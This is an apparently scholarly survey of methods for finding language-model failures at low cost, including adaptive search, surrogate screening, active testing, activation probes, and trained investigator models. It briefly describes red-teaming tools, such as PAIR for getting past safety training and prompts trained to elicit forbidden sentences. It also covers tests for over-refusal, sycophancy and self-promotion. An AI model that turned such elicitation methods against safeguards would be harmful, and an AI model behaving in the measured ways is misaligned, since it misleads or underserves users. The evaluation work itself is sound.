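Adaptive search is well suited to finding factual errors, because a model that is wrong about one obscure river may well be wrong about its tributaries. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method based on this idea, called stochastic error ascent (SEA).

SEA asks the target model questions based on passages from a large knowledge base. When the model gets some wrong, SEA retrieves passages similar in meaning to the ones behind those errors and bases its next questions on them. It retrieves at two levels, documents and paragraphs, which avoids comparing every paragraph in the knowledge base with every error. SEA also links errors in a graph of one-way connections to model how they spread from passage to passage, and uses the graph to identify failure modes.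 The process repeats until the query budget runs out.

The target models' weights were private. Song and colleagues compared SEA with two methods that use a language model to invent tests. In Automated Capability Discovery, one model proposes tasks for another. *AutoBencher*, by Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), is already adaptive. It uses a language model to propose descriptions of possible test sets, write questions to match, and refine the descriptions to make the questions harder or meet another stated goal.

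| SEA compared with | Errors found | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Capability Discovery | 40.7 times more | 599 times lower |
| AutoBencher | 26.7% more | 9 times lower |

The comparison with AutoBencher is more informative, and SEA's advantage there is mostly its lower cost. If the counts and costs come from the same runs, SEA found about a quarter more errors than AutoBencher at about a seventh of the total cost, which is about a ninth of the cost per error. Part of the saving may come from cheaper question writing, so SEA may not have cut queries to the target model by the same factor.

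Song and colleagues also found that models from different families tend to fail on related passages. A tester could therefore start testing a new model on the passages that an older model got wrong.

### Dividing the budget with a tree

SEA looks for errors near earlier errors. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also sets aside part of the budget for new topics. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games, which use it to choose which moves to examine further.

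Each node of ProbeLLM's tree is a question that the target model has already answered. The tree has two main branches. On the "Macro" branch, a test-writing model writes questions on topics unlike those tried so far. On the "Micro" branch, it changes details of an existing question, such as a name. The search starts from benchmark questions that the target model got wrong, and each round has four steps:

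1. The UCB rule chooses between Macro and Micro, then works down that branch to a question to build on. In this case $\hat p$ is the share of failures among the questions already built on a given node.
2. The test-writing model writes a new question and a reference answer, with web search and a Python interpreter to help it get the answer right. On the Macro branch, it first sees a representative sample of earlier questions and an instruction to choose a different topic.
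3. The target model answers, and the judge compares its answer with the reference.
4. The algorithm adds the result to the counts of every node on the path, which changes where the next round goes.

In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the tests and served as the judge. Huang and colleagues tested 12 target models, with 100 rounds on each of five benchmarks. That made 500 queries per model, not counting those used to find the starting failures. Four of the models had undisclosed sizes. The other eight ranged from OLMo 3, with 7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion in total. Each test cost less than $0.10 on average, so a full run on one model cost less than $50.

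DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36% to 46% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, and Devstral 2, with 123 billion parameters, failed 44% to 66%. Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with other methods only on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which failed 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions, 38% to 67% of AutoDetect's and 35% to 46% of PAIR's. AutoDetect looks for weak topics and writes harder questions about them. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the target's answers, but its designers built it to get past safety training rather than to find wrong answers.

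The tree search may not explain all of this lead. Huang and colleagues say ProbeLLM's questions were better partly because it used web search and Python, which would also help a non-adaptive search. The methods also ran on different schedules, with 200 separate trials each for AutoDetect and PAIR. Better evidence for adaptive choice is that questions deeper in the tree, which build on more earlier results, produced more failures on four of the five benchmarks.

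The measured failure rate also depends on which model writes the tests. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 41% of the questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% when the weaker Llama 3.3 70B did. A weaker model may write more wrong reference answers, which would cause correct replies to be counted as failures. Human annotators who checked a sample of ProbeLLM's tests rated about 94% of the reference answers correct. If the other 6% all produced false failures, they would account for about a sixth of the failures of a model with a 36% failure rate.

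### From failures to failure modes

ProbeLLM then groups the failures. For each one, GPT-5.2 describes the mistake, and an embedding model processes the question and the description together. If it processed only the question, two chemistry problems might end up in the same group even if the target model misread one and miscalculated the other.

The clustering program HDBSCAN finds dense groups of embeddings and leaves outliers ungrouped. A language model then describes each group from a few typical failures and some from the group's edge. Each edge failure comes with the most similar question that the target model got right, which helps keep the description from being too broad.

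For DeepSeek-V3.2, failures on the existing benchmarks formed 4 groups with an average of 30 failures each, while the failures ProbeLLM found formed 10 groups with an average of 11. The totals are similar, so a larger number of failures doesn't explain the extra groups. The annotators also saw sets of five failures, four from one group and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time.

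Many failures fitted no group. Among the five models for which Huang and colleagues report it, the share of such failures ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The groups also depend on the clustering program's settings. Pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the target model.

### Benchmarks made from templates

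ProbeLLM uses each question only once, so its results don't distinguish a chance mistake from one the model makes consistently. Repeated testing is easier on benchmarks built from templates, which can generate any number of similar questions by changing the names and numbers. *QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) searches such benchmarks for templates that the target model fails almost every time.

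QuickScope keeps a working set of templates and calculates a confidence interval for each one's failure rate. Half of every batch of queries goes to the template with the highest failure rate so far. The other half goes to templates with high upper confidence bounds, including new ones, which the algorithm draws partly at random and partly from the predictions of a surrogate model. Once the lower end of a template's interval passes a threshold, such as a failure rate of 90%, the template counts as certified. In the basic version, it then gets no more queries, which leaves more of the budget for other templates.

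The main target model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, whose size is undisclosed, and each run used 20,000 queries. The baseline spread the same number evenly over the templates. One of the benchmarks, DyVal, has 4,440 templates of reasoning problems, so each gets four or five queries under an even spread. If the model's true failure rate on a template is 60%, it has a 13% chance of failing all four of four queries, which would make the template look as hard as one it always fails.

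Lundy and colleagues retested each method's top templates until each had at least 200 results. On DyVal and on a set of grid puzzles, QuickScope's ten hardest templates had an average failure rate above 99%, compared with below 98% when tests were spread evenly across templates. The gain is small because GPT-5.4 nano, run with reasoning off, fails so many templates that evenly spread tests also find very hard ones. QuickScope's intervals are more useful. On both benchmarks, they contained the retested failure rates of all top 100 templates.

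The failures a search finds depend heavily on what the tester tells it to look for. When QuickScope searched DyVal for the highest failure rate, most of its top 100 templates were long, deeply nested problems. When it searched for failures that were surprising for such simple problems, 89 of the top 100 were shallow. Only six templates appeared on both lists. A developer would probably learn more from the second list, since small models are expected to fail at ten-step calculations.

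### Where adaptive choice breaks down

An algorithm that chooses from a pool can't find a failure that the pool doesn't contain. BlenderBot failed on 1.1% of random inputs from ConvAI2, so its 116,000 lines include about 1,300 that make BlenderBot fail. Lee and colleagues found about 860 of them with Bayesian choice. Even a perfect algorithm could not have exceeded a 6.4% failure rate with 20,000 queries, because it would have run out of failures. Editing the inputs raised the rate to 44%, but edits of a few words stay close to the pool. SEA is limited in the same way by its knowledge base, and QuickScope by its templates. The invented refunds in the earlier example require a mix of two languages, so they would never turn up in tests drawn from a pool of English messages.

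Adaptive choice also wastes queries if similar inputs don't fail alike. Huang and colleagues prove that Micro questions will confirm a failure mode, but the proof assumes that every question close enough to a failure has at least some minimum chance $p_{\min}$ of failing too. The chance of finding another failure in $n$ independent tries is then at least

$$1 - (1 - p_{\min})^n$$

With $p_{\min}$ at 20%, ten tries succeed at least 89% of the time. But when a model fails by chance in one answer out of ten thousand, as in the earlier example of the two medicines, a hundred variations on the first failure have only a 1% chance of producing another. Repeating the original input a few times before trying variations takes little compute and identifies many of these chance failures.

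A search can use up its budget on failures like the first ones it finds, even when failures do cluster. In one run on DyVal, QuickScope certified 81 templates, all arithmetic problems. Lundy and colleagues then added a penalty for templates similar to those already certified. The run with the penalty certified only 46, but six were linear equations, which the first run had missed. The penalty in Bayesian red teaming has the same purpose, but it compares wording, so it can treat two failures with the same cause as different if they are worded differently.

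Leaving the choice to a language model may make this problem worse. In *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), leading models given interactive tasks with a limited number of moves explored too little and often did much worse than simple rules for balancing exploration and exploitation. One of the remedies it tested, splitting the budget into several independent runs, improved the results and would be easy to copy in a search for failures. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh, 2026) found that a model tends to settle too early if a single prompt asks it both to set the strategy and to propose the next candidate. Giving the two jobs to separate agents worked better. Neither paper is about searching for failures.

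A more basic problem is that the rarest failures give an adaptive search little to learn from. ProbeLLM starts from questions the target model has already failed. If the model fails one benchmark question in a thousand, collecting ten failures takes about 10,000 queries, while the search itself uses only 100. Bayesian red teaming can start without a failure because its judge gives graded scores, which show which passing answers came closer to failing. But even on the hardest pool in the table, random choice found a failure about every 125 queries. At a rate of one in a million, 20,000 random queries would have a 98% chance of finding none, and the surrogate would have to learn entirely from differences among passing answers.

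## Predicting failures before running the large model

An adaptive search has to run the target model to learn where it fails. Surrogate screening first uses a surrogate model that takes little compute to rank a large pool of inputs by predicted risk of failure, then runs the target model only on the riskiest inputs.

### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a tester has a million prompts and the target model fails on 1,000 of them. Random testing takes an average of 1,000 queries to find each failure. A surrogate that uses one fortieth as much compute per run (the size ratio between the 7-billion-parameter question writer and Gopher) can score all the prompts with the compute of 25,000 target queries. Suppose the 20,000 prompts it ranks riskiest include 600 of the failures. If the tester runs the target model on those 20,000, the total compute equals 45,000 target queries, or 75 per failure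 found.

In general, let $N$ be the size of the pool, $K$ the number of prompts the target model runs on, $c$ the cost of a surrogate run as a fraction of a query, and $\rho$ the share of all failures that land in the top $K$. Screening then beats random testing by a factor of

$$\frac{\rho}{c + K/N} = \frac{0.6}{0.025 + 0.02} \approx 13$$

The surrogate uses more than half of the compute in this example. With the same ranking, finding each failure would take the compute of 33 large-model queries if the surrogate used none, and 200 if each surrogate run used a tenth of the compute of a query.

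The factor of 13 doesn't depend on how rare the failures are, provided the surrogate ranks them equally well. But if only one prompt in a million fails, finding a failure still takes 75,000 queries, a thirteenth as many as with random testing.

The tester also doesn't know that the surrogate missed 400 failures. They are spread over the other 980,000 prompts, about one in 2,450, so running the large model on 10,000 of those prompts chosen at random would find about four. That is enough for a rough estimate of $\rho$, also called recall. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) addresses the same problem in filtering documents with a language model. The user sets a recall target and a budget for the large model, and the algorithm must meet the target while letting through as few unwanted documents as possible. The paper assumes that running the small model takes almost no compute, which would be a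 bad assumption here.

### A classifier trained on the target's answers

Some surrogates predict whether the target model will fail on a prompt without answering the prompt themselves. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, used one to look for harmless requests that a model refuses, such as a question about how to kill time on a long flight. For each of 25 target models, they labelled 30,000 prompts by whether the target refused them, and trained a small text classifier on these labels. The classifier picked out prompts that the target would probably refuse. A language model wrote harmless variations on these, and the classifier screened the variations too.

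Pu and colleagues calculated the final refusal rates from the target models' own answers, so the classifier's mistakes could waste queries but wouldn't be counted as refusals. The method needs only black-box access to the target. The largest target of known size had 72 billion parameters.

Labelling the prompts took 30,000 queries per target, more than the target model receives in the whole worked example. Running that many makes sense only if the classifier then screens a much larger pool. The classifier also needs enough failures to learn from, and if one prompt in a thousand fails, 30,000 queries yield only about 30. *100x Cost & Latency Reduction* (2026), which tested cheap substitutes for language models in database searches, found that a substitute can't learn the large model's decisions when it has too few examples of the rarer class.

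Some of the "safe" labels will be wrong as well. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) first drew five answers to each of 5,694 prompts. In one setting, 4,923 prompts produced no failure at first, but 790 of them failed under deeper sampling of up to 150 answers per prompt. In the other setting, 214 of the 5,610 prompts with no initial failure later failed. A classifier trained on the first five answers would have learned that all these prompts were safe. The paper addresses this with a predictor that uses the text of the prompt to select which apparently safe prompts to sample further.

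A signal that takes little compute to produce may also not help. In *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a sampler guided by an automatic signal of likely errors did no better than uniform sampling with the same budget when only failures confirmed by auditors were counted.

### Do small models fail where large ones do?

A smaller language model can act as a surrogate without any training on the target's answers. The tester runs it on every prompt and ranks the prompts by how badly the smaller model does or how much its answers vary. This helps only if the two models tend to fail on the same prompts.

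Small and large models often fail in the same ways. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) sorted the mistakes of several Qwen2.5 models on two sets of mathematics problems into failure modes. The three small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, had a very similar mix of modes to the 72-billion-parameter model, and combining the three gave a closer match than any one alone. Llama models showed the same pattern. A tester could therefore use small models to decide which kinds of mistake to look for in a large one. But a matching mix doesn't show that a small model can predict which prompts a large one will fail on, because two models can make the same share of arithmetic slips on entirely different questions.

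*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the answers of 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rate was about two percentage points higher when the same company had made both models, and it rose with the models' accuracy. The two models agreed on 69% of all questions, and on 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong.

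These averages imply that a typical model got about 29% of the questions wrong and that a second model also missed about 57% of those. If errors were unrelated, the second model would have missed only about 29% of them. Testing a model only on questions that another model has failed would therefore roughly double the failure rate. This gain is much smaller than the one in the worked example, where the top 20,000 prompts fail 30 times as often as the pool.

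A small model's probabilities may carry more information than whether its answers are right or wrong. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on ten datasets and checked whether a change of training data that made a test example harder for the small model also made it harder for the large one. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, this was true for the great majority of examples, even though the small models did no better than guessing. The link was weaker on SQuAD, a reading test. The experiment studied changes in training data, so it supports screening only indirectly, but it suggests that a surrogate can be useful even on a task it can't do.

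### Failures that only the large model has

A small surrogate's main weakness is that it gives low scores to prompts that only the large model fails on. For instance, a small model that can't read a language will never give detailed harmful advice in it, but a larger model might.

The best evidence on how common such failures are comes from models that read images as well as text. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested each of 19 open-weight models from four families on 29,386 benchmark questions. The largest model had 241 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active. For each type of question, they compared every smaller model with every larger one in its family. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly. Those 375 comparisons included 4,342 different questions, or 15% of the total, that a smaller model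 got right and a larger one got wrong.

More than half of the cases involved neighbouring sizes. Between the smallest and largest models in each family, the smaller one did better in only 9 of 666 comparisons. But a larger model that does better overall can still fail questions that the smaller one gets right, and the figure of 4,342 does not include those failures.

On some tasks, the small model's failures can overlap very little with the large model's. On 150 jigsaw questions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model failed 57 and the 4-billion-parameter one failed 24, with only 13 questions in common. A tester who ran the larger model only on the smaller one's failures would have missed 44 of its 57 failures. This was one of the most extreme results in the study. A surrogate with graded scores might do better, because it can assign a high risk to a question it only just gets right.

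Some of these failures are probably due to chance. Each model answered each question once, without step-by-step reasoning. When Saxena and colleagues asked for such reasoning, the larger models correctly answered 43.5% of the questions they had failed. Human reviewers judged about 84% of a sample of the failures to be genuine and attributed the rest to ambiguous questions or faulty answer keys. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) warned that chance differences between training runs can hide the effect of size on a single example. It averaged over many runs of BERT, an early and much smaller language model, and still concluded that larger models are not better on every example.

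All of these failures are wrong answers to benchmark questions. Rare harmful answers from a text model with a hundred billion parameters could overlap with a small model's failures much more or much less than these do.

### Active testing

Screening finds failures but distorts the estimate of how often they occur. Active testing uses a surrogate to choose inputs and still gives an unbiased estimate. One way to do this is importance sampling, with higher sampling probabilities for inputs that the surrogate predicts will be informative.

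Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used an estimator called LURE. Let $\ell_m$ be the loss on the $m$-th input drawn, for instance 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and $q_m$ the probability with which the method drew that input. With $M$ draws from a pool of $N$, and no input drawn twice, an even draw would have given that input the probability $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$. The estimate is

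$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m \ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

If every remaining input is equally likely to be drawn, each weight $v_m$ is 1 and the estimate is an ordinary average. When the pool is much larger than the sample, an input drawn with twice the uniform probability gets a weight of about 1/2, and one drawn with a tenth of the uniform probability gets a weight of about 10.

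The targets included Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 billion both worked well as the surrogate. In the main comparison, with budgets of up to 400 labels, active testing cut the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32% relative to random selection. Random selection would need about 47% more labels to do as well.

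LURE's weights become a problem when the surrogate is confident and wrong. If it gives an input a very low probability and the target model fails there, that failure gets a huge weight and can dominate the estimate. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that two adaptations of LURE to longer, written-out answers did no better than random choice. The paper's own method sorts the pool into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each.

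Neyman allocation is the classical rule for dividing a sample among strata. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ inputs and the loss within it has standard deviation $\sigma_h$, the number of draws should be

$$m_h \propto N_h \sigma_h$$

For a failure rate $p_h$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. Suppose a pool has 8,000 easy inputs that fail 1% of the time and 2,000 hard ones that fail 30% of the time, so the overall rate is 6.8%. With 200 queries, the rule assigns 93 to the easy inputs and 107 to the hard ones. A tester who sees 1 failure among the easy inputs and 32 among the hard ones weights each stratum by its size:

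$$0.8 \times \frac{1}{93} + 0.2 \times \frac{32}{107} \approx 6.8\%$$

The standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. Random testing would need around 430 queries to match it.

Nobody knows $\sigma_h$ in advance, so Liu and colleagues use the surrogate's consistency in its place. They have the surrogate answer every input ten times and sort the inputs into five strata by how much the answers vary in meaning. Because the draws within each stratum are random, a poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

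### Saving labels and saving queries

Active testing was designed to reduce the number of labels (correct answers or verdicts) that people must supply. In its standard form, it runs the target model on the whole pool before choosing which inputs to label. With a pool of 10,000 and 400 labels, that takes 10,000 queries, whereas random testing could reach the same accuracy with about 590 labels and 590 queries. The median saving of 32% is for this standard form, so it applies only to labels.

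Berrada and colleagues also tried choosing inputs from the surrogate's predictions alone, so that the target model runs only on the chosen inputs. This still worked well for selecting inputs for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. In a related test, the labels already existed and the only aim was to run the target model less. Choosing with the surrogate beat random choice on three of four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

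These versions save queries, but the surrogate must be run on the whole pool. If each run takes a tenth of the target's compute, running the surrogate on 10,000 inputs takes as much compute as 1,000 target queries. Even if the query-saving version kept the full 32% gain, it would save fewer than 200 queries. It reduces total compute only if the surrogate uses far less compute per run, or if the tester uses the same scores for many target models.

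Liu and colleagues' method runs the target model only on the inputs it labels, so it reduces labels and queries equally. The last column below shows the size of each pool multiplied by ten, the number of surrogate answers per input.

| Benchmark | Surrogate and target | Labels at random | Labels with the surrogate | Surrogate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen3.5, 4 and 9 billion parameters | 200 | 144 | 30,000 |
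| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3.5, 2 and 4 billion | 340 | 266 | 120,320 |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4, sizes undisclosed | 30 | 22 | 1,980 |
| MMBench | Qwen3-VL, 2 and 4 billion | 80 | 68 | 43,290 |

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using 1,980 answers from the small model reduced the number needed from the large model by eight. This lowers the cost of computation only if each small-model answer costs less than about 1/250 as much as a large-model answer. The trade makes sense when several experts have to check every label.

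Bad labels can also mislead active testing. Berrada and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter surrogate to choose examples from a dataset of film reviews, which led them to examples on which the target model seemed badly wrong. Of the 45 worst, 75% had the wrong label.

### Reading the target model's activations

The target model's own activations can also predict failure. Once the model has processed the prompt, and before it writes anything, the tester records the list of numbers $h$ at one layer. A linear probe turns them into a prediction:

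$$\hat p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The tester fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on prompts whose outcomes are already known. The method needs white-box access and hardware that can run the target model. It saves the computation of generating the answer, which is most of the total for a model that reasons at length. With a 200-token prompt and a 10,000-token answer, reading the prompt takes about 2% of the computation. The method would save little on short answers like those of the Gopher chatbot.

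Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen pass. A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The next table applies different AUROC values to the worked example, with the same million prompts and a probe that uses a fortieth of the compute of a query. It assumes that the risk scores of failures and passes follow bell curves of equal width.

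| AUROC | Failures in the top 20,000 | Cost per failure, in queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 75 |
| 0.88 | 345 | 130 |
| 0.78 | 167 | 270 |
| 0.64 | 61 | 740 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 2,250 |

The surrogate in the worked example was therefore very good. At 0.64, screening saves little compared with random testing, which takes 1,000 queries per failure.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested a probe on the activations of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using 444 programming tasks with one answer each. The probe scored 0.88. Prompt length alone scored 0.66, since long tasks tend to be harder. After Di Cicco removed the effect of length from the activations, the probe still scored 0.84.

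Probes have also worked on a larger model, though not for every kind of question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, the probe scored 0.83 on new trivia questions and 0.88 on questions about cities, but 0.50 on school mathematics problems, which is no better than chance. A classifier given only the question's text did slightly better than the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but usually did worse than the probe on new subjects. A tester with black-box access may therefore lose little accuracy by using the text alone, as long as the training questions resemble the test questions.

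Training directly on mathematics problems gives better results, but the results get worse when the model reasons for longer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion parameters, at three reasoning settings. They counted a question as a failure if the most common of five answers was wrong.

| Reasoning | Questions right | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Words of the question only |
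|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The scores are averages over three benchmarks, one of which has only 30 questions. The model got 28 of those right at the high setting, so a third of the average depends on just two failures, and the non-linear probe's apparent recovery may be noise. The decline also appeared in a separate test on nearly 3,000 competition problems. The rank correlation between the linear probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one, and the non-linear probe did even worse.

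One plausible reason is that a long chain of reasoning can go wrong, or correct itself, in ways that the prompt doesn't determine. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) tries to address this by forecasting the activations that the answer would produce, then applying to them a probe trained on real answers. This method predicted behaviour better than a direct probe on the prompt in all four groups of behaviours tested, though some gains were small.

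Probes can also miss many failures when applied after the model has written its reasoning. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil (2026) applied a probe to incorrect reasoning from an 8-billion-parameter model. The probe missed 81% of the cases in which a single step had made the attempt unrecoverable, and 47% of those in which another attempt would have succeeded. A probe with a different training design was better at detecting the first kind and worse at detecting the second, so a tester who relies on one probe may overlook a class of failures.

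Unlike small surrogates, probes can in principle detect failures peculiar to the target model. In the tests of GPT-OSS-20B, the probe predicted failures better than ratings of how hard people find the problems did. But training a probe requires examples of failure. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed only about 160 labelled questions to train a robust probe, on datasets chosen to have plenty of both right and wrong answers. If one prompt in a thousand fails, 160 random prompts have an 85% chance of containing no failures. Collecting 80 failures by random sampling would then take about 80,000 queries, which is nearly twice as much compute as the entire screening in the worked example.

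## Having a model write the test inputs

A test-writing model can create new inputs, while surrogates and probes can only rank existing ones. Perez and colleagues used Gopher to write test inputs in 2022. Training can teach such a model which inputs tend to make the target model fail. This training takes many queries but is done only once, whereas a search such as ARCA starts over for every new failure.

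### When training pays off

Suppose it takes $c_0$ queries on average to find a failure without training and $c_1$ with a trained test-writing model, and the training itself takes $T$ queries. Finding $F$ failures then takes $c_0F$ queries without training and $T + c_1F$ with it. The two costs are equal at

$$F = \frac{T}{c_0 - c_1}$$

With $T$ = 100,000, $c_0$ = 1,000 and $c_1$ = 10, training reduces the total number of queries if the tester needs more than about 101 failures. A tester who needs only one failure, to show that a problem exists, should skip the training. A developer who wants a thousand examples would use 110,000 queries with training and a million without.

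When failures are common, the writer has to find more of them before training it saves compute overall. The Gopher chatbot failed on about one in 27 questions from an untrained writer. If $c_1$ is still 10, the same training would save compute only after nearly 6,000 failures. If only one random input in 100,000 causes a failure, the training would make up for the compute it used after a single failure. But the formula assumes that the training works. This is least certain when failures are rare, which is also when training would save the most, because the writer needs failures to learn from and 100,000 random inputs would contain only about one.

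The formula also leaves out the test-writing model's compute, which is small if that model is much smaller than the target. For texts of similar length, a test-writing model with a fortieth of the target's parameters uses a fortieth of the compute of a target query to write a test, and about three times that to train on it. Together, these add about 10% to the compute used for the training queries.

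### Prompted auditors

The simplest test-writing model needs no training. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an open-source tool from Anthropic that turns a description of a behaviour into a set of scored tests. It needs only black-box access to the target model and works in four stages:

1. A language model reads the description, along with any example conversations, and writes a fuller account of what the tester wants to measure.
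2. It writes detailed scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. Each includes a situation, a simulated user and standing instructions for the target model.
3. A language model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools, while the target model responds. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and a second judge writes a report on the whole set.

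A score of 7 or more counts as showing the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 leading models for four behaviours, including delusional sycophancy (going along with a user's delusions) and a model's bias in favour of itself. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour in each model, or 19,200 conversations in all. Each turn of a conversation is a separate query. Designing and generating the four benchmarks took only a few days.

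To check that Bloom detects what it should, Gupta and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 hidden instructions to behave in one of ten odd ways. They ran 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, and repeated this three times. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. Scores from Claude Opus 4.1, the usual judge, also matched people's scores fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 on 40 hand-labelled conversations.

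Bloom's rates depend heavily on which model plays the user. One altered model, instructed to become more and more peppy, scored about six points above the ordinary model on the ten-point scale when Opus 4.1 played the user, but only about one point above it when GPT-5 did. The scenarios are designed to bring out the behaviour, so the rates are more useful for comparing models under the same settings than for estimating how often users would see it.

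Sets of this size are poorly suited to finding rare behaviours. If none of 100 conversations shows a behaviour, its rate on such scenarios could still be 3%. Bloom also doesn't get better at finding the behaviour with use, because it writes its scenarios before the target model has answered anything. $T$ is close to zero, but $c_1$ doesn't change. Gupta and colleagues recommend exploring first with Petri, another Anthropic tool, which can rewind a conversation and try a different reply, and then using Bloom to measure the behaviours Petri finds.

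### Investigators that learn from the target

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a model, which they call an investigator, to write prompts that bring out whatever behaviour the tester describes. They trained it on thousands of behaviours, so it can work on a new one without a fresh search. The investigator and the main target were both 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

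Collecting a model's answer to a given prompt is easier than finding a prompt that leads to a given answer. Li and colleagues therefore recorded the target model's answers to ordinary prompts and trained the investigator model to guess the prompt from the answer. This step needs no examples of failures. In the next step, called direct preference optimisation, the investigator writes several prompts for each desired answer, and the training favours the ones that make the answer more probable. The tester needs log-probabilities from the target model to compare the prompts, so black-box access is not enough.

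When the tester has only a description of a behaviour, another model first writes an answer that would fit the description. The investigator then looks for a prompt that leads to that answer. Going straight from the description to a prompt worked significantly worse.

One test used 3,600 false claims based on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. One such claim is that the colour red angers bulls. Without mentioning it, the investigator asked which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke the bull. The target model replied that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull's instinct to charge. A second test used 3,804 descriptions of odd behaviour from a psychiatric manual, such as reporting intrusive thoughts. The investigator had 25 tries at each claim or description, or about 90,000 tries in the first test and 95,000 in the second.

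| Investigator's training | Misconceptions brought out | Odd behaviours brought out |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing prompts from answers | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| The same, then preference training | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| Several rounds of preference training, combined | 85.2% | 80.7% |

The first step accounts for most of the success, which helps when failures are rare, because that step doesn't require any failures. But the comparison doesn't include an untrained test-writing model, so it doesn't measure $c_0$ or show how many queries the training saved.

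The success rates may also be too high, because the target model judged its own answers. In one success, the prompt told the story of someone turning into a vampire, and the target model continued it with details about an enzyme in vampire saliva. This counted as support for the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, though most readers would call it fiction.

Training an investigator can take more than the 100,000 queries in the example. In a simpler experiment, which aimed to make the target model reproduce given passages, Li and colleagues used a million prompts with their answers for the first step. A round of preference training on 25,000 passages, with five candidate prompts for each, adds 125,000 runs of the target. If each failure then took 990 fewer queries to find, as in the example, the investigator would have to find about 1,100 failures to save as many queries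 as its training used.

A tester could save most of this by training the prompt-writing model against a small model and using its prompts on a large one, if they still worked there. Li and colleagues tested this on 574 sentences that a model should not write, again with 25 tries each. Prompts from training against the 8-billion-parameter Llama got that model to write 98.8% of the sentences and Llama 3.3 70B to write 75.8%, but got only 9% to 12% from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose sizes are undisclosed. *GPT-Red* (2026) also found that tests learned against one model don't always transfer to another, so a tester may have to repeat the training for each new target.

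### A lower bound on rare behaviour

Preference training requires some prompts to score higher than others. If the target model passes every test, a reward based only on the judge's verdict gives the investigator nothing to learn from. Transluce, a non-profit lab where several of Li's co-authors work, addressed this with the propensity bound, or PRBO. According to Transluce's entry on 3Blue1Brown's careers page, *3b1b Talent*, the PRBO is a lower bound on how often and how much a model's answers meet a criterion written in plain language.

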